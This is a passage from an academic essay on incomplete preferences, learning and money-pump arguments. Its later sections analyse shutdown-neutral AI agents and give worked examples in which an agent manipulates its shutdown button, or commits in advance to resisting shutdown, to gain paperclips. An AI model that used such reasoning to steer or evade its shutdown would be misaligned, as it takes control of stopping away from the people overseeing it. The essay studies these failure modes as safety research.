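| Both are hers | −4 to 6: gap | −4 to 6: gap | −4 to 6: gap |

In the first row, the gap behaves like one that comes from beliefs about a coin. In the second, she allows every prior, which produces belief inertia. Only conclusive evidence helps her then, but eating a meal provides it.

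The third row could describe a diner who has eaten both dishes for years. She enjoys the curry more as food, but the stew matters to her because her grandmother made it. Neither way of valuing the dishes is a guess about a hidden fact, so no meal is evidence for one over the other. Even if she assigned probabilities to them, further meals would not change those probabilities.

The diners in the second and third rows make the same choices between the dishes at first, but they may want different menus. In *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) use Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might resolve, and assertive incompleteness, where the person holds that the options can't be ranked. In their model, someone with a tentative gap that she expects to resolve prefers a menu with both options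 to a menu with only one. Someone with an assertive gap would rather be given either option alone, because facing a choice she can't settle is unpleasant. Their extreme example comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live.

Asking the diner whether she would pay to keep both dishes on the menu is therefore a reasonable but inconclusive test of which kind of gap she has. Kraus and Sagi (2002), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, point out that Kreps's theory doesn't rule out someone who likes larger menus, whatever is on them. She might also be following a rule of thumb. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* analyzes an agent who leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt, and finds that even the slightest indecisiveness then makes her prefer flexibility.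 Arlegi and colleagues reply that this result depends on assuming the indecision will eventually pass.

Choices between menus also don't reveal her probabilities. The diner above gives each taste a probability of ½. Another diner might give taste 1 a probability of only 0.2 but have more at stake under it, valuing the curry at 25 and the stew at 10 under taste 1, and at 1.25 and 3.75 under taste 2. On average, she too values the curry at 6, the stew at 5 and the choice between them at 8. The two diners would even respond the same way to a friend's advice. But the first has a 50 percent chance of ending up preferring the curry and the second only 20 percent, so an observer can't predict from their choices which way either will settle. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) solves this problem under certain conditions by letting menus depend on events that anyone can observe. If the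 weather affects what the diner feels like eating, for example, her choices between weather-dependent menus can reveal her probabilities.

### Learning by eating

In most models of flexibility, the agent's tastes become clear before she chooses. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models an agent who has to discover her tastes by consuming things. She starts with a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, learns an item's utility when she consumes it, and updates by Bayes' rule. If her tastes for similar things are related, she also learns about items she hasn't tried. The diner with two possible tastes needs only one plate of curry, because learning whether its value is 10 or 2 also tells her what the stew is worth to her. In Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), *Learning the Krepsian State*, the agent learns only how the things she has consumed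 compare with each other, so the diner would have to eat both dishes.

Cooke's agent has a reason to experiment. In his example, a commuter knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber. To add some numbers, suppose the bus is worth 5 to her and Uber has a 35 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 65 percent chance of being worth 2. Uber's expected value is 4.8, so she takes the bus if she is making only one trip. If she faces the same choice tomorrow, taking the bus both times is worth 10, but trying Uber today and then taking whichever she likes better is worth 4.8 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 5 = 11.55.

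The commuter takes the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening only because the number of further commutes she expects has changed. She has a single prior over her tastes and complete preferences throughout, but an observer might suspect a preference gap. This is a difficulty for Thornley's behavioral definition of a lack of preference. To apply it, a tester would have to make sure that the agent had nothing to gain from exploring.

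Kraus and Sagi's agent doesn't need probabilities for her future tastes. At each date she has a partial ranking, and her choices follow some complete ranking that respects it. She never chooses something she was earlier willing to rule out. Learning what she likes can therefore close a gap in her ranking in either direction, but it can't overturn a preference she already had.

Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, prove that a learner can reach complete preferences in a fixed number of steps. She starts with no ranking of n options, ranks exactly one more pair at each step, never reverses a ranking and always keeps her preferences transitive. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, she can rank five dishes completely in ten steps. This result follows from the assumption that every step adds a pair. Abul Naga and Papi note that if some steps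 may teach her nothing, she may still have gaps at the end. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that tastes will become complete.

"Learning" in this model also includes being exposed to persuasive marketing or becoming aware of a social norm, either of which might give someone a new taste without showing her anything about the taste she had. The five dishes have 120 possible final rankings, and the axioms don't single out any of them as correct. If experience only reveals tastes, a diner should end up with the same ranking whatever order she tries the dishes in, but if it forms them, the order could matter. For example, someone who starts with strong black coffee may never learn to like coffee, while someone who starts with milk and sugar may come to like it black.

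In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between styles of music, either all familiar or all unfamiliar, and observed how satisfied they were after each choice. In the best-fitting model, people learn their tastes by listening, can tire of a style, and explore at random less and less. People explored more at first when the styles were unfamiliar, as we would expect if they were finding out what they liked. But people kept exploring throughout the experiment even when the styles were familiar and they had less to find out. Boredom could explain that, and so could preference gaps that listening doesn't close.

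### Ignorance, vagueness and the absence of a ranking

Philosophers disagree about why someone who knows two options well may still be unable to rank them. If a ranking exists and she just doesn't know it, more knowledge would close the gap, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that acquiring that knowledge may be practically impossible.

John Broome holds that "better" is vague in these cases, as "bald" is. If a man is a borderline case, counting his hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald. Similarly, another plate of curry needn't settle which dish is better. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, or sharpenings. One option is definitely better than another only if it is better on every sharpening. This is the unanimity rule with sharpenings in place of utility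 functions.

Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of gap. His argument relied on the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. For holidays, he prefers large countries to others but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, yet if "large" is made precise in a way that excludes France, the two are equally good. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions.

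Broome's remaining argument for vagueness uses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose he turns down a fairly safe journey in order to stay, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous route. If staying is neither better nor worse than either journey, each choice seems permissible, yet he ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. If "better" is merely vague, every way of making it precise makes one of his two choices wrong, though not always the same one. Vagueness therefore explains well why the pair of choices looks like a mistake, but the case is weaker evidence that every gap is vagueness, since someone could accept that each choice was permissible and the result unfortunate.

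Joseph Raz thinks that values can be incomparable, so that the lawyer's career and the clarinettist's have no ranking to discover. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang says that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good, because they can be "on a par". For example, Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity, but neither was more creative and they weren't equal. Derek Parfit defended a related idea he called imprecision, which he said would be "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". On any of these views, a preference gap can remain even when people know all the facts.

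Chang also describes a way to close such a gap without learning anything. Sartre's student could give himself a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. This changes what he values, so it is consistent with the proof about sure outcomes. Broome points out, though, that the student could still have a gap after taking all his commitments into account. Chang also accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without committing to anything.

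Tasting can't show which of these views is right. If the diner's preference gap remains after a hundred plates of each dish, a defender of the ignorance view can say that she knows how they taste but still doesn't know how to weigh their merits. If the gap closes, an opponent can say that the meals gave her a new taste.

### Losing a taste along with a belief

Evidence can also remove a taste that is tied to a belief. The patient who trusted two doctors lost such a taste, but only after a scan result that one doctor had thought impossible. An invented example shows that an agent who discards priors that fit the evidence badly can lose a taste much more easily.

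A cook has learned from two teachers and keeps each teacher's beliefs together with that teacher's tastes, so her permitted pairs of beliefs and tastes are (p₁, u₁) and (p₂, u₂). She is comparing a curry and a stew that are already cooked and contain no tomatoes. The first teacher expects 80 percent of this season's crates of tomatoes to be good and prefers the curry. The second expects 40 percent to be good and prefers the stew. The cook prefers one dish to another only if both pairs rank it higher, so she has a preference gap between these two.

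She then opens ten crates, and eight are good. This result is 2⁸/3² ≈ 28 times as probable under the first teacher's forecast as under the second's. If she updates prior by prior, she keeps both pairs and her gap remains. If she instead applies a likelihood-ratio test like Epstein and Schneider's with a threshold of 0.05, the second forecast fails, because its likelihood is 0.035 times the first's. She drops that forecast along with the second teacher's taste, and she now prefers the curry.

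If only two of the next ten crates are good, the total is ten out of twenty, which is about 58 times as probable under the second forecast as under the first. Applying the test to the whole record now restores the second pair and drops the first. The cook switches to preferring the stew, although she has learned nothing about either dish. Anyone who could choose which crates she opened could therefore control which dish she prefers.

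If she trusted the teachers' tastes only because she thought they understood food, a bad forecast would be some reason to trust the second teacher less. But it would be a poor reason to abandon a taste she had made her own. She could keep both tastes by pairing each with both forecasts, as the ordinary unanimity rule does, and then no number of tomatoes would close her gap.

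## An agent that trades its way to complete preferences

The cook's taste changed because of evidence about tomatoes. A taste-based gap might also close without evidence, because an agent that leaves it open can end up worse off by trading.

Suppose Raz's chooser has a law job with a raise. She prefers it to the same job without the raise, but has a preference gap between either version of the job and a place in an orchestra. If someone offers to swap her law job for the orchestra, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer the job. If someone then offers to swap the orchestra for the law job without the raise, she may accept that too. She would then have lost the raise and gained nothing, and this can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start.

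This pair of trades is a money pump. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley credits this version to Ruth Chang. It involves an option A, a slightly worse version A−, and an option B that the agent can't rank against either. An agent that tossed a fair coin to decide whether to accept each offer would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

Her preferences permit this loss but don't force it, since she could have turned down either offer without acting against any of them. Circular preferences can force a loss. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs offers that make someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pay for what she could have kept, even if she foresees every offer and reasons backward from the last.

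### Would a capable agent fill its gaps in advance?

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that capable agents will avoid such losses by coming to maximize expected utility, which requires complete preferences. The chooser could protect herself by deciding that the orchestra is exactly as good as the law job with the raise, because she would then refuse the second swap. An agent that satisfies POST has a preference gap between any two runs of different lengths. It could protect itself in the same way, but it would then have a preference about when it shuts down.

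Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" in support of this argument. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that supports it. The best-known ones, by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage, list the axioms that preferences must satisfy for an agent to count as maximizing expected utility. Neither theorem is about losses. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

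Money-pump arguments connect preference gaps with losses, but Gustafsson uses them to establish what rationality requires. One of his principles is that rational preferences must not force an irrational choice in any possible situation, so his argument doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. That likelihood matters a great deal when forecasting what an artificial agent will do, because an agent that rarely meets such offers loses little by keeping its gaps.

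### A committee that trades vetoes

John Wentworth and David Lorell give another reason to expect gaps to close. They picture an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto over every trade. These vetoes protect the committee from the money pump, but they can also block trades that would benefit every member. Suppose the committee starts with the law job without the raise, and can swap first for the orchestra and then for the job with the raise. Every member prefers the final result, but one vetoes the first swap. The members would do better to agree in advance to allow both swaps.

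In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth applies this idea to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent commits in advance to making the button get pressed in some situations and preventing a press in others, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of a press unchanged.

The paperclip agent can illustrate this with invented numbers. Its utility for a short run includes a constant c, which is the value of stopping early and can be any number. The agent is equally likely to get a slow job or a fast one, and it learns which before anyone presses the button.

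| Plan | Slow job | Fast job |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Runs on, 2 paperclips | Stops early, 1 paperclip |
| Cause a press in the slow job, prevent one in the fast job | Stops early, 1 paperclip | Runs on, 10 paperclips |

The first plan has an expected utility of 1.5 + c/2 and the second 5.5 + c/2. The second is better by 4 whatever c is, so under the unanimity rule the agent prefers to manipulate the button, even though no improvement could close its preference gap between a short run and a long one. The chance of an early stop is still ½, but the people with the button no longer decide when it happens.

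The agent still has the same set of utility functions, but it now acts as if it had settled on a single value of c. In the slow job, it stops early with 1 paperclip instead of running on for 2, which fits only values above 1. In the fast job, it runs on for 10 instead of stopping early with 1, which fits only values below 9. An agent with complete preferences and c = 5 would make the same choices. Leaving the button alone in both jobs fits no single value, because c would have to be below 1 in the slow job and above 9 in the fast one.

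This holds more generally in the paperclip model. Suppose c has limits and the agent can randomize between plans. Then if no other plan beats a given plan for every c, that plan is a best plan for at least one c. So an agent that never passes up an improvement will look from the outside as though it had no gap.

Sami Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for this kind of effect, in which repeated choices remove an agent's preference gaps in practice. Wentworth thinks an agent with gaps would make the same commitments as a committee of subagents, although he told Petersen he had never worked through the mathematics.

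### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990 that an agent can avoid money pumps by resolute choice, which means picking a plan and carrying it out even if it would later prefer to do something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that such an agent can depart from expected utility theory without choosing a dominated strategy. For instance, it doesn't have to pay to avoid information, whereas the agent with the fair coin and the envelope might.

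Thornley suggests a less demanding policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A chooser who had given up the law job with the raise would then refuse the same job without it. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows every offer in advance and can reason backward from the last one.

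For the proof, suppose the chooser has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would then have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

Under this policy, an agent's choices depend on its past. Someone who gave up the raise must refuse the lower-paid law job, while someone who started in the orchestra may take it. Gustafsson considers this dependence irrational. Thornley replies that engineers need to know only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it plainly can. That is a good answer to the money pump, but it doesn't help with Wentworth's example, where the agent makes and sticks to a plan to manipulate the button.

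### What Petersen proves

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies in general. The proofs build on a choice rule called Strong Maximality, which Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent that follows the rule first rejects every option it ranks below another. It then rejects any remaining option it considers exactly as good as one it has rejected. For instance, if the chooser were indifferent between the lower-paid law job and a teaching job, she would reject both when the better-paid law job was available, even if she couldn't rank teaching against the better-paid job.

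Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans that pass Bradley's test and follows any of them that was not worse than another available plan at an earlier point. This second requirement only narrows the choice among plans that already pass the test, so the agent never has to choose against its current preferences. In the money pump, it stops the chooser from swapping the orchestra for the lower-paid law job.

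The theorems assume that the agent has stable preferences and a single probability distribution. In place of transitivity, they require only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict preference. Under these assumptions, an agent that follows the rule and reasons backward from its last choice never carries out a plan worse than another it could have followed, even when it is uncertain about events along the way. If the agent instead makes a new plan at each step, the proof for uncertain cases also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

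These results refute the claim that agents with preference gaps must lose out, but they don't answer Wentworth. In the two-job example, leaving the button alone is worse for every c, so Petersen's rule forbids it. When Wentworth suggested that the agent would make further commitments, Petersen replied that the theorems show it has no way to do predictably better. That is true, but in this example the only reason it can't do better is that the rule already makes it manipulate the button.

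### When the agent doesn't foresee its options

Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of options an agent may choose. Whether this happens depends on what the agent knows about its future choices.

| What the agent knows | Does trammelling occur? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| It knows its future choices, or has probabilities for them | No | Conceptual argument |
| It overlooks some choices, but they lead only to outcomes it already knew about | No | Theorem |
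| It overlooks choices that lead to new outcomes | Sometimes, within a limit | Theorem |

For the first case, Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it could have picked either, and following through on its choice doesn't reduce the options it had at the start.

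In the last case, the agent does lose options. Suppose the chooser gives up the law job with the raise for the orchestra, believing this to be final, and then gets a surprise offer of the law job without the raise. To avoid ending up with less than she could have had, she must refuse, although she can't rank that job against the orchestra. More surprise offers could restrict her further, because each time she turns down a better-paid law job, she must also rule out every law job that pays less.

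Petersen shows that this process has a limit if the agent's options fall into separate groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group and no two from different groups. The number of options between which its choice stays open is then at least the number of groups. For a POST-agent, each run length is a group, so with ten lengths it can always choose freely among at least ten runs, including the best of each length. (The theorem leaves out chance events, which Petersen planned to study later.)

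The limit does not apply to the local gaps that most people have, because their options don't divide into such groups. Suppose c must lie between −10 and 10. The agent can compare a long run with 12 paperclips to a long run with 20, and a long run with 20 to a short run with 5, but it can't compare the long run with 12 to the short run with 5. The theorem therefore guarantees that a gap will survive only if no improvement can close it, and doesn't establish what repeated surprises would do to smaller gaps.

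### One run or many

In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule just moves all the trammelling to the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan, and that from then on the agent acts as though it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent choosing among A, an improved version A+, and B might pick B today and A+ if given the same options again.

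Both are right, but about different tests. If a tester runs many fresh copies of an agent, some will choose A and others B, and the split will stay the same when A+ replaces A. By the small-improvement test, this is a preference gap. But a tester who watches one copy carry out its plan may see only choices that an agent with complete preferences could also make.

The second test matters more for shutdown, because people must be able to stop the particular agent that is running. So Wentworth wants the preference gap to show in the agent's behavior, so that it never spends resources to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and relies on the further conditions in Thornley's proposal.

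### Can trading make a neutral agent resist?

Thornley replies in a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. An agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it when resisting means giving something up, so no sequence of trades will reverse that preference.

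Thornley considers whether an agent could acquire a preference for a particular long run over a particular short one, and then resist shutdown to get the long run. To acquire that preference by trading, the agent would have to face a choice between the two runs with the length of each guaranteed. To resist shutdown, it would then have to face a choice in which either action could lead to either length. The agent would therefore have to give some lengths a probability of zero and later a positive one, which an agent that updates by Bayes' rule never does.

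This reply works when the agent must decide whether to resist in a situation it already knows about, but it is weaker when the agent can commit itself beforehand. Suppose neither length is guaranteed in the two-job example. If the agent leaves the button alone, it has a 10 percent chance of stopping early in the slow job and 90 percent in the fast one. Manipulating the button swaps these chances and leaves the agent with half a paperclip less in either job.

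Once the agent knows which job it has, manipulating the button makes it half a paperclip worse off whether it stops early or late, so a neutral agent reliably leaves the button alone. The comparison is different before the agent knows which job it has.

| Plan | Paperclips if it stops early | Average paperclips if it stops late | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
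| Commit to manipulating it in both jobs | 0.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 |

An agent that follows Neutrality+ therefore makes the commitment if it can bind itself. Thornley considered a similar case, in which the agent could build a robot to resist on its behalf, and answered that designers should ensure the agent has to give something up to make such commitments. But a fully resolute agent can commit without giving anything up, because resolute choice means carrying out a plan even against its later preferences. Using resolute choice to prevent money pumps would then undermine Thornley's safeguard.

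Thornley's less demanding policy avoids this problem. It applies only when the agent can't rank its options, so it would never lead the agent to manipulate the button once manipulation had become the worse option. So designers would want an agent that remembers what it has turned down but can't bind itself any further.

Such an agent would still face another kind of money pump, because neutral agents violate independence. Resolute choice would avoid these pumps only in its stronger form. Thornley acknowledges that an agent might modify its own preferences to avoid them, but expects this to be difficult and to take a lot of resources. A neutral agent would also choose the method that used the fewest resources, and people would probably notice it.

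### The same trades when the gap comes from beliefs

An agent whose gap comes from beliefs is vulnerable to the same money pump. Suppose a bet yields 1 unit of utility if it wins, and her two priors give it a 0.4 and a 0.7 chance of winning. She has a gap between the bet and a sure 0.55, and between the bet and a sure 0.54. If she swaps 0.55 for the bet and then the bet for 0.54, she ends up 0.01 worse off.

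But evidence may arrive between the two swaps. Suppose that after taking the bet she will hear a report, right 80 percent of the time, on whether it will win. If the report is unfavorable, her range for the bet falls to between 0.14 and 0.37, and she prefers to sell it for 0.54. If the report is favorable, she keeps the bet. This plan is worth 0.62 under the first prior and 0.77 under the second, so she prefers it to the sure 0.55 under both. Her best plan can therefore include both trades, even though making them without the report would be a mistake.

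The policy of never accepting anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent the sale, since she has turned down 0.55. She would have to keep a bet worth at most 0.37. Thornley's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the agent's preferences stay fixed between offers, and here the report changes them. An agent whose preference gap comes from beliefs should apply the policy to whole plans, as Petersen's rule does, although Petersen's proofs cover only agents with a single probability distribution.

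Filling a gap in advance also has less lasting effect when the gap comes from beliefs. Suppose an agent with Walley's set of priors for a coin, with s = 2, protects herself from money pumps by settling on the prior that starts with a 0.9 probability of heads. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, she puts the probability of heads at 0.606. If she had kept the whole set, her probabilities would range from 0.588 to 0.608, so her arbitrary choice of prior hardly matters. (It would still matter for someone like the official, whose data could never distinguish between her priors.) But if the paperclip agent protects itself by settling on c = 5, nothing it learns about paperclips will correct that number.
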